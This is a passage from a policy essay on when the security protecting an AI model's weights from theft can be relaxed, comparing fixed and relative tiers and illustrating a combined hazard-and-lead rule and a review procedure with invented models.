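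Once a published model beats Heron on general benchmarks, the two laws treat Heron differently. Heron leaves 4E091 if matching the published model takes more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It may also leave the Code's security commitment, depending on what "inferior" means. But it keeps its systemic-risk status, because its 2 × 10²⁶ operations are still far above 10²⁵, and that status carries a legal duty to provide adequate cybersecurity. The developer could argue that very little protection is adequate for a model nobody needs to steal, but it would have to persuade the Commission, which could ask about the pathogen coaching.

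4E091 and the White House framework impose no requirements on the published model. Under the AI Act, the developer of a published model with systemic risk must still test it and report incidents if it offers the model in the EU, although protecting the weights from theft would be pointless. Those tests could show whether the model matches Heron at the dangerous task, which Heron's developer would need to know before guarding Heron's weights less closely.

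## Arguments for fixed and for relative tiers

People who want to relax the protection of an old model usually argue first that it is no longer at the frontier. This can mean that someone has built a better model or that someone has released the weights of one. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, defines frontier models as the most advanced at a given time. It names seven for May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic keeps closed, and DeepSeek V4, which anyone can download. A closed model like Opus 4.7 lowers only the strategic value of the models it overtakes, while an open one like DeepSeek V4 can also lower their marginal uplift.

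Sexton's list leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Outsiders can test published models, but they can't be sure where any model ranks among all models because companies hold back some of their best.

Protection against criminals should not be relaxed just because closed models have overtaken a model, as Heron showed. The serious arguments for relative rules therefore concern published models and the cost of guarding old models that no longer add much.

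### What it costs to keep guarding old models

RAND expects SL4 to reduce a company's productivity considerably, especially in research, because researchers need access to the weights. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on whether the government should restrict the publication of weights. In the part titled *Policy Approaches*, the agency says restrictions would slow work on bias and on interpretability, which is the study of how a model works inside. A high security tier has a similar but milder effect, because fewer staff and invited researchers can work with the model directly.

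NTIA also describes structured access as a partial remedy. Outsiders do specified tasks with a model, possibly including further training, without receiving the weights. That would cover a lot of research on a retired model. Interpretability research is harder to do this way because researchers need to read the model's internal signals, and the developer would have to build an interface that exposes them safely.

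The cost also depends on how many models a company keeps. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a company that never lowered a tier would have 190 models after ten years, though some would be open-weight and many would never have needed a high tier. Most of the spending would go to company-wide controls, as with Anthropic's ASL-3, so the hundredth model would cost much less to protect than the first. The cost argument is therefore fairly weak at SL3 but stronger at SL4 and above, where each extra copy may need its own isolated hardware.

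### How many models a fixed threshold covers

Fixed thresholds, especially those that count training operations, also cover more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates how many notable models, such as those that are state of the art or highly cited, will pass 10²⁶ operations. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training, and assumes that other models will be spread below it much as they have been since 2010.

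| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 | Models released in 2030 with over 10% of the largest run's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

The middle columns are running totals, and the last column covers a single year. In a separate forecast of released models, 45 to 148 exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 (median 81), and 103 to 306 exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ (median 165).

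The last column shows what a relative threshold would cover if a law set it at a tenth of the largest run. In the median scenario regulators would have about 11 new models to deal with in 2030, which looks manageable. But Epoch AI also expects the largest run to grow by a factor of 4.6 a year. A model that was the largest in the world on its release would fall below a tenth of the largest run after

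$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4.6} \approx 1.5 \text{ years}$$

The model would not have changed in those 18 months. If Heron's protection depended on this threshold, it would already have ended, even though Heron could still coach users on pathogens.

It is hard to tell whether the forecast is coming true, because no public count for 2026 seems to exist. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, plus 22 that the researchers couldn't rule out, but its newest entries date from mid-2025. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶, and the latter's is speculative. Sexton wrote of "a handful" in May 2026, but he was relying on those 2025 figures.

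The indirect evidence is mixed. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, down from 98 in 2024. Epoch AI's median scenario assumed that the number of notable models with known training compute would grow by 18 per cent a year. The two figures don't cover quite the same models, and late additions could raise the 2025 count. Training runs have kept growing, so the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP may be rising even if the total isn't.

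OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how long they trained them, so outsiders increasingly have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but with an error of that size the true figure could be 0.7 × 10²⁵, below the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

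The growing count is a good objection to fixed thresholds that use training operations. It matters much less for capability thresholds, because a model that can't help anybody make a pathogen doesn't cross a threshold for that ability, even if it took 10²⁷ operations to train. Thresholds based on operations or weights also miss models they ought to catch. NTIA's *Recommendations* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights and beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests. Only the older model met an American legal definition based partly on having tens of billions of weights.

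ESM3 was trained on proteins using about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it individually. But the Commission may not be ready to do so. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports, citing an internal document, that the Commission has put off work on the criteria for designating such models. The EU could also change the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

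### The marginal-risk argument

The best argument for relative tiers is that guarding a model achieves little if a thief can download one just as good. The argument grew out of a debate about publishing weights, in which critics of restrictions argued that the government should look at marginal risk, the risk that publication adds to what people can already do.

NTIA largely accepted this in 2024. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting publication then, but also too little to rule out future restrictions. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act if a threshold was crossed. The government would also track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the lag between closed and open-weight models. NTIA reasoned that once an ability appears in an open-weight model, nobody may be able to remove it,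 so restrictions work best beforehand. It also wanted officials to ask whether they could reduce a risk at a later stage, for example by controlling the physical materials for a weapon. On this point it cited a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a property of a model.

NTIA quotes a rule of thumb that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three quarters each year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost about $25 million in a year and $390,000 in four. That is within the budget of the gangs that SL3 is meant to stop, since RAND allows them up to $1 million for one operation. NTIA saw a reason to narrow a threshold, because one that covered such models would be nearly impossible to enforce, and a reason to widen it, because models of the same size would also be getting more dangerous. The argument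 for narrowing is weaker for weights, because a gang that can pay for the chips still needs the skills and data to train a model, and stealing a finished one would give it the benefit of both.

Özcan and colleagues replied in 2025 that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, and that governments could discover a dangerous ability only after somebody had published a model that has it. The evidence that models help with hacking has grown since then, because open-weight models can now build working attacks. It is less clear that ordinary people are worse off. Polls from June and September 2026, reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This mildly supports the view that defences and other obstacles still matter more than models. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals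 would miss most attacks on companies.

NTIA's conclusion that there was too little evidence to restrict publication doesn't mean there is too little evidence to protect old weights from theft. A ban on publication deprives researchers and small companies of something useful, so it is fair to ask the government for strong evidence first. Nobody with a legitimate use loses anything when a developer prevents a theft. The developer only has to weigh the harm from a theft against the cost of its own precautions, and a fairly small marginal risk could justify SL3.

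### When permanence matters

Defenders of fixed rules reply that a thief keeps stolen weights for good, so the relevant measure is the total harm he could do over all the following months. For Heron, this total can be calculated from the scores in the earlier example by summing the harm that the stolen copy adds in each month after the theft, assuming that defences don't improve.

| Month of the theft | Hacking: total added harm, all later months | Pathogen coaching: total added harm, next 24 months |
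|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5 | 378 |
| 6 | 20 | 450 |
| 11 | 0 | 510 |

The totals are in points multiplied by months and are meaningful only in comparison with each other. For pathogen coaching, the permanence of a theft is a very strong argument. No published model comes close to Heron, so the total has no natural end, and it grows as people learn to get more out of Heron. For hacking, permanence is a good argument at release but a bad one by month 11, because a thief would keep his copy forever but everybody would have something better.

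The figures in the hacking column depend on open-weight models continuing to improve. If their developers stopped publishing at month 6, with the best published model at 96, a theft that month would add 306 over the next two years instead of 20. Companies do change their minds about publishing, and governments may force them to stop. A developer should therefore wait until it can download a substitute before lowering a tier. Lowering it earlier relies on the same kind of forecast that led American officials to raise the computer limit for servers that mostly didn't arrive.

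Better elicitation improves published models too, which weakens it as an argument for fixed tiers. If a new harness adds 10 points to both Heron and the best open-weight model, a thief gains no more from Heron than before, although both models are now more dangerous. Better elicitation is a reason not to lower a tier when no published model has the ability, or when the new technique improves the closed model more. The only way to know whether it does is to try the technique on both models, which OpenAI's researchers didn't do when they compared gpt-oss with its competitors.

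A fixed rule doesn't automatically account for better elicitation either, because a model just below the threshold stays in its low tier until somebody retests it.

### Small steps and careless releases

OpenAI's researchers warned that developers could reach a dangerous ability by publishing a series of models that each add only a little. A series of thefts could have the same result under a relative rule that allows a margin of error. Suppose a closed model loses its protection when it scores within 4 points of the best published model. If a thief steals it and posts it online, the best published score rises, and a slightly stronger closed model loses its protection too.

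An easy fix is to allow no margin near the danger level, so any closed model that might reach that level keeps its tier unless a published model has already reached it. Another is to measure every model against a fixed date, as Anthropic does, but then the developer gets no credit when a real substitute appears. The first fix gives up less because it lets the tier fall in that case.

A related complaint is that relative tiers let the least careful company set the standard for everybody else, which seems unfair. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Under a relative rule, publishing it also lowers the security required for every closed model that is weaker at the same task. But once the model is public, guarding the weaker ones doesn't protect anybody from that ability, and a fixed rule can't undo the publication.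 The complaint is therefore an argument for controlling what companies publish, rather than for fixed tiers.

It does apply to security when the published model is only a partial substitute. The EU's Code of Practice and OpenAI's clause on careless rivals both leave this case open. So a relative rule needs to compare models one ability at a time and keep the tier that the most dangerous ability requires.

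### What each rule rewards

A rule that sets a model's tier by its rank among all models gives developers an incentive to build stronger ones. If Heron needs SL3 only while it is the strongest model, its developer can stop paying for Heron's SL3 protection by building a stronger one, just when a careful company might want to slow down. The incentive is probably small, because the new model would itself need SL3, and no company would pay to train a model just to save on security. But it still favors building faster, and its effects accumulate because each new release lowers the protection on the one before it. A company that releases quickly ends up with many dangerous models in a low tier.

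A rule based on published models avoids this, because a developer can't lower its old model's tier by building a better one and keeping it closed. It could still lower the tier by publishing a model that was as good at the dangerous task. Doing that to save money on security would be very expensive for a company that sells access to its models, but it could tempt one that publishes its old models anyway. xAI, for example, would have little reason to guard Grok 3 carefully if it intended to release the weights in six months.

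Under relative tiers, a careless release can relax the security requirements for every developer. Competitors all save money when this happens, so they have little reason to object. The public loses, but it usually has no part in the decision.

Fixed rules also create bad incentives. If crossing a capability threshold means a company must protect a model's weights at a high tier forever, the company has a reason to test less thoroughly for that capability, or to reword the threshold so that fewer models cross it. A permanent duty also encourages some good behaviour, since a company could avoid it by removing dangerous data before training or by deleting models it no longer needs. On balance, a rule that never lets a model's tier fall probably produces more evasion than one that allows it under narrow and demanding conditions, because people are more honest about a result they have some hope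 of revising.

### Taking the higher of two tiers

The arguments for lowering a tier with age are mostly about strategic value, and the arguments against are mostly about misuse. This suggests giving every model two tiers and applying the higher one. The hazard tier depends on what a thief could do with the model, and the lead tier depends on the advantage that a rival would gain from having it:

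$$T(t) = \max(H,\ L(t))$$

The hazard tier, *H*, stays the same until somebody shows that the danger has gone or that the original judgement was wrong. The lead tier, *L(t)*, can lapse with time. A criminal group wants a dangerous ability and has no use for a lead, but a state may want both, so a lead tier should be strong enough to stop states.

One scheme could assign a model a hazard tier of SL3 if it can give serious help with a weapon, and SL2 otherwise. A model ahead of everything a rival state's developers have would also get a lead tier of SL4 for a year after release. Its developer would renew that tier for six months at a time while the model stayed ahead. After that, the lead tier would drop to SL2.

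| Model | Description | Hazard tier | Lead tier at release | Lead tier now | Combined tier now | Tier now if only the top-ranked model gets SL4 and the rest get SL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Two months old; the most capable model in the world; coaches as well as Heron | SL3 | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |
| Heron | Two years old; ranks fifth; nothing published matches its pathogen coaching | SL3 | SL4 | SL2 | SL3 | SL2 |
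| Wren | Six months old; small protein model that helps to design toxins; poor at everything else | SL3 | SL2 | SL2 | SL3 | SL2 |
| Plover | Three years old; once the most capable; testers found no dangerous ability | SL2 | SL4 | SL2 | SL2 | SL2 |

A fixed rule alone would give each model its hazard tier, which would leave Osprey at SL3, where a foreign intelligence service could probably steal it. Ranking alone would protect Osprey but put Heron and Wren within reach of criminals. The combined rule avoids both problems and still lets Plover's developer stop paying for SL4. Under it, Heron would have started one level higher than its developer put it, and come down one level instead of two.

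The lead tier has to compare a model with the rival state's own models. Suppose Heron scores 112, its best American competitor scores 144 and the best Chinese model scores 104. Heron's developer has lost its commercial lead, but a Chinese laboratory would still gain 8 points by stealing Heron. If the rule compared Heron with all models, the lead tier would lapse too soon. Comparing it only with the rival state's models also avoids giving its developer an extra reason to build a stronger model, because a developer's own next model doesn't end the lead of its last one.

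The rule's most serious weakness is that Plover's tier depends on tests from three years ago. Plover would be at SL2 by default even if it had a dangerous ability that nobody looked for, or that only shows up with a better harness. The developer should at least retest a model with current tools before its lead tier lapses. Retesting makes the lapse slower and more expensive, so the rule saves less.

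The one-year period is also a guess. A lead lasts longer when companies pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the autumn of 2026, but it can also be short. GPT-5.5 took about a month to match Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated attack. Renewing the tier allows for a long lead, but only if the developer knows what its rivals have, and a state's best models may be secret. A developer that wants to save money can also overestimate how quickly foreign laboratories are catching up.

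The rule is most burdensome when a model is new, because SL4 then applies during the months when engineers most need the weights to fix faults, improve the model and serve it to customers. The burden eases later, when the model has retired and strong protection would be easy anyway. The combined rule sets only a minimum, so a developer may protect a retired model more strongly than before, but the rule gives no reason to do so.

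Old weights may keep some strategic value that the lead tier doesn't account for. A laboratory can train a stolen model further, or study it to learn how its developer built it, even after its own models have caught up on tests. It's hard to say how valuable this is.

Finally, like every fixed rule, the hazard tier doesn't adjust on its own when circumstances change. If somebody published a model tomorrow that coached biology graduates as well as Heron does, the combined rule would keep Heron at SL3 until somebody reviewed the hazard tier, because the formula doesn't account for published substitutes. This omission is deliberate, since an automatic exit would depend on the kind of general comparison that could lower Heron's tier by mistake. But somebody then has to make the comparison for each dangerous ability, and has to be trusted to get it right.

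## How a tier could be lowered

Under the combined rule, a model's hazard tier stays the same until somebody reviews it. Governments already conduct similar reviews of official secrets and dangerous pathogens, but the rules differ on what happens if nobody acts.

### Secrets that expire and secrets that don't

In December 2009 President Obama signed Executive Order 13526, which sets the American rules for classified information. According to the White House's *Classified National Security Information*, the order established for the first time that no record may stay classified indefinitely. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, so a record from 2001 will be declassified at the end of 2026 unless an agency obtains an exemption.

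The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* explains how an agency gets an exemption. The agency must choose from nine permitted reasons, describe the information narrowly, justify keeping it secret and set a later date for declassifying it. It must send the request to an interagency panel at least a year before the information is due to be declassified, and if the panel doesn't approve, the classification lapses. One permitted reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*, is that release would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The key design concepts of such weapons can stay secret for up to 75 years.

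Information about the design of nuclear weapons is covered by a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, as Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generation and Review of Documents Containing Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*, documents that contain it are never declassified automatically and stay classified until an authorised person declassifies them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also required officials to protect information that might be Restricted Data as at least Confidential until they had decided whether it was, much as Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution.

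The U.S. Code also has a procedure for restoring weapon-design information to the Restricted Data category after officials have removed it. The procedure works while the information is still in government hands, but not if a foreign agent has already copied it.

The 25-year rule requires people who want to keep information secret to justify doing so, whereas Restricted Data stays secret unless someone justifies releasing it. The combined rule applies the first default to a model's lead tier and the second to its hazard tier.

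### Five agents leave the pathogen list

American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must follow special security rules. The health and agriculture departments keep the list of agents and by law must review all of it every two years, even if nobody has asked for a change.

The review that finished in December 2024 removed five agents from the select agent list, effective 16 January 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, 2024). They were three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people; African horse sickness virus; and *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, a mould-like organism that attacks maize (Federal Register, 2024). APHIS (2024), the agriculture department's inspection service, said that removing regulatory barriers would greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics,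 and it expected more institutions to be able to study the five agents safely. APHIS had published its proposal in January 2024 and considered public comments before deciding.

This reason is about the cost of protection, and it resembles the case for giving researchers easier access to old weights. The review didn't relax everything, though. The health department kept the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin in Tier 1, the most strictly controlled group, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024).

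A laboratory can grow any amount of *Brucella* from one vial, so a sample can be copied, like a weight file and unlike plutonium. Officials could put *Brucella* back on the list, and laboratories would again have to follow the rules. But officials would struggle to trace every sample that changed hands while it was off the list.

### Showing that a precaution was unnecessary

A developer that raised a tier because it couldn't rule out a danger can lower the tier once it has ruled the danger out. This is the only ground on which Anthropic said it might lower Opus 4's tier.

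A model that fails every test of a task may still be able to do it. If testers try a task 60 times and the model always fails, its true success rate could still be nearly 5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). A thief who runs the model on his own computers can keep trying, and at a 5 per cent success rate he has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts. For tasks where the thief can easily check the result, as in much of hacking, testers need to make about as many attempts as he could make.

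Trials with people have the same problem. The 2025 laboratory trial in biology couldn't rule out that models made novices up to 2.62 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range narrows roughly with the square root of the number of participants. If a developer decided beforehand that anything below 1.5 times was harmless, it would need about 370 participants instead of 153 to rule out a larger effect, even if models made no difference at all.

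A well-run trial can also mislead if it tests the wrong people. If novices can't culture cells with a model's help, that is little evidence of what a biology graduate could do with it. If a later test contradicts the first, the developer can restore the old tier the same day, but that won't protect a copy of the weights that has already been stolen.

### Finding an equal among published models

A developer that wants to rely on a published substitute has to download it and test it beside its own model. Both models need the same tools, the same budget per task and the same amount of further training. The developer also has to compare the results task by task, because two models with equal totals may solve different tasks. If each model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks but only 45 of those are the same, a thief who already has the published model could solve 15 more tasks by stealing the closed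 one.

Running costs matter too. If the published model needs a rack of expensive chips and the closed one runs on a good desktop computer, a small gang may still prefer to steal the closed one.

Nobody can withdraw a published model once people have copies, so it will remain available as a substitute for the protected model even if its developer regrets the release. But the two models might not stay equal, so the protected model's developer has to repeat the comparison when better techniques appear.

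### Relying on better defences

Defences justify a lower tier only if they protect the people a thief would attack. Suppose 10,000 clinics use the same booking software and 98 per cent have installed the latest security fix. A thief can still scan for the other 200. In biology, the equivalent evidence would be how many people have had a vaccine and how quickly others could get it, neither of which is shown by a successful vaccine trial.

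Defences can also get worse. Software companies add new flaws with new versions, vaccine stocks expire and governments cut budgets. The developer doesn't control these changes and may not hear about them. It can raise the tier again, but a thief who stole the weights while defences were good can wait until they weaken. Better defences alone seem too weak a reason to lower the tier for a pathogen. The case is stronger for hacking, where defenders who prepare for the newest models usually stop older ones too.

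### Removing the dangerous ability

Unlearning means training or editing a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge. Like the down-blending of uranium, it protects against thieves only if they can't easily reverse it.

In experiments published in 2025, a short period of further training generally brought back much of the knowledge that researchers had tried to remove, sometimes even when the training text was only loosely related to it. This suggests that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of deleting it. Leaving dangerous text out of the original training data held up better, but that can't be done for a model that already exists. Özcan and colleagues list unlearning among possible safeguards for open-weight models, and describe such safeguards as early-stage and technically demanding. A developer reviewing an old model in 2026 should therefore assume that the knowledge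 can be recovered until its own testers have tried and failed to recover it.

The testers need a standard for how hard it must be to restore an ability before it counts as removed. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* suggests that repurposing a model whose profiling abilities have been removed should cost more than it is worth. That standard is hard to apply to weapons, because nobody can say what a pathogen is worth to a terrorist group. It would be better to compare the cost of restoring the ability with the cost of teaching it to a published model that never had it. If restoring it costs $20,000 and teaching it costs $2 million, a thief still saves $1.98 million by stealing the edited model, so its tier shouldn't fall.

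A downgrade on this ground covers only the edited file. The original still has the ability, so it has to stay at its old tier. Keeping the original lets the developer undo the edit if it also damaged useful knowledge, such as what a vaccine researcher needs. If a thief takes the edited file and somebody later finds a new way to recover the removed knowledge, the developer can do nothing about the stolen copy.

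### Destroying every copy

If no copy of the weights exists, there is nothing left to protect. The developer has to show that it found every copy, which may include backups, versions saved during training, files at cloud companies and disks from machines it no longer uses. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for organisations to keep retired hardware in secure storage, track who has handled it and then destroy it, since somebody might otherwise recover weights from it. Encryption makes the job easier, because if every copy has always been encrypted with one key, the developer can make them all useless by destroying the key.

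None of this shows that a thief didn't take a copy years ago. RAND's controls also call for records of access to computing facilities, but these are kept for 90 days, which is too short to show who had access before then. A developer that wants to end protection because it has destroyed the weights has to keep those records for the whole life of the model.

Destruction is also the only one of the five grounds that the developer can't reverse, and the developer might later need the weights, for example to investigate how somebody misused the model. Anthropic has ruled out destruction for its released models by promising to keep their weights.

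### A procedure for lowering a tier

The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which covers the highest of RAND's levels, applies to any model that passes a capability threshold chosen by the company. It has no procedure for removing a model and no schedule for reviewing one, though it does have a schedule for reviewing jobs. The standard ranks jobs on five "sensitivity levels", from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custodians of the weights at SenL-5. Companies review each job's level every year, and rescreen the people in those jobs every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

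A developer could build a procedure from parts of other systems. The developer would first write down which of the five grounds it relies on and what result would be good enough, which would make it harder to adjust the standard after seeing a disappointing score. American agencies have to be similarly specific when they ask to keep a secret.

Next, the developer lists every copy of the weights and every model derived from them, including versions with further training, compressed versions and smaller models trained on the original's answers. Each derived model keeps its parent's tier until testers have examined it separately, because further training may have made it more dangerous than its parent. Backups are easy to forget, and leaving one on an unguarded disk is dangerous even if the main copy was moved properly. The downgrade is also pointless if the company must still run an expensive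 vault for a backup. An unused backup can stay at the old tier if that costs little.

The testers then examine the model with the best tools available at the time of the review, including further training that the relevant thieves could afford. They should record which tools they used. Thiergart and colleagues similarly ask companies to record which version of a detector screened incoming data, so that the companies can screen it again when detectors improve. The testers' record would show a developer, for example, that the last test of an old model used a harness from 2025.

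Outside reviewers should see all the results, including failed tests, and have the power to refuse a lower tier. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI are the obvious candidates to review the hacking tests, while a commercial laboratory might worry about losing the developer as a customer. METR's (2025) template for companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice includes independent external assessors in its section on monitoring after release, but METR cautions that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. If the reviewers don't answer in time, the tier should stay where it is. The panel on official secrets has the opposite default, because information loses its protection unless the panel approves keeping it protected.

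After the reviewers agree, the developer should wait six months and test again. The delay gives it time to find forgotten copies, and the second test shows how quickly people are learning to get more out of the model. If a model's score is below the danger level and rising steadily, the time before it reaches that level is:

$$\text{months left} = \frac{\text{danger level} - \text{current score}}{\text{points gained per month}}$$

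A model that scored 80 in January and 83 in July is gaining half a point a month. If the danger begins at 100, the model will reach it in another 34 months at that rate, and the next review should come well before then. Real gains are rarely this steady, so a big new technique should trigger an immediate review.

Moving the weights to a lower-tier system creates a risk. Under the SL5 standard, a large weight file can leave its isolated network only on encrypted physical media, and two people have to authorise operations on the weights. If a downgrade meant carrying the file out of that network, a spy might wait for that day to steal it. The developer can reduce the risk by moving the file encrypted and decrypting it only inside the new system.

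The procedure could easily cost more than it saves. If nobody uses an old model, storing it offline in an encrypted vault is cheaper and safer than testing it for months. The procedure makes sense mainly for old models that staff or customers still use often enough for strong security to get in their way.

### An example from December 2026

Curlew, another invented model, came out in June 2025. Its developer assigned it SL3 for hacking and biology, both as precautions, and SL4 for its lead over foreign laboratories. The highest tier applies, so its weights have been at SL4 since. Researchers want to work on the weights more freely, and in December 2026 the developer asks outside reviewers to approve SL2.

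For hacking, the developer bases its case on published models. The developer's testers give Curlew and the best open-weight model the same tools and the same 100 tasks. The open-weight model solves 66 and Curlew solves 48, including 3 that the open-weight model misses. The open-weight model solves two of those with more attempts, and the third, an attack on factory equipment, after a day of further training that any capable gang could do. The reviewers accept SL2 for hacking. A result like this is plausible because Curlew is 18 months old and open-weight models' measured lag in hacking is much shorter.

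For biology, the developer hopes to show that its precaution was unnecessary. The danger level on the pathogen test is 100. Curlew scored 92 at release 18 months ago and now scores 97 with current tools. At that rate, it would reach 100 in about 11 months. The best open-weight model scores 88. The developer then tries unlearning, which lowers Curlew's score to 61, but outside testers get it back to 95 with $20,000 of further training. The criminals that SL3 is meant to stop could easily afford that, so the reviewers keep Curlew at SL3 for biology.

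The lead is easier to judge. Chinese companies have published models that beat Curlew on general tests, and a Chinese laboratory can use at least the models published in its own country. The developer also checks whether the file would reveal any secret design methods that the developer still uses. It finds only one, which rivals have since published. The reviewers agree that Curlew no longer needs SL4.

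| Domain | Tier at release | Finding in December 2026 | Tier the reviewers accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | SL3 | An open-weight model can do all the same attacks | SL2 |
| Biology | SL3 | Curlew is 3 points below the danger level, and no open-weight model matches it | SL3 |
| Commercial lead | SL4 | Published Chinese models are better | SL2 |

The highest tier in the last column is SL3, so Curlew can drop only one level, though its developer asked for two. It stays at SL4 during the six-month wait and moves to SL3 in June 2027 if a second round of tests gives the same results.

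The list of derived models has two entries. Curlew Mini, a small version for phones, scores at most 70 on the pathogen test even after further training, and it passes every other check, so the reviewers accept SL2 for it. The other model, which the developer trained on laboratory data for a drug company, scores 103. It has to stay at SL3 at least, and the reviewers tell the developer to find out how the drug company stores its copy.
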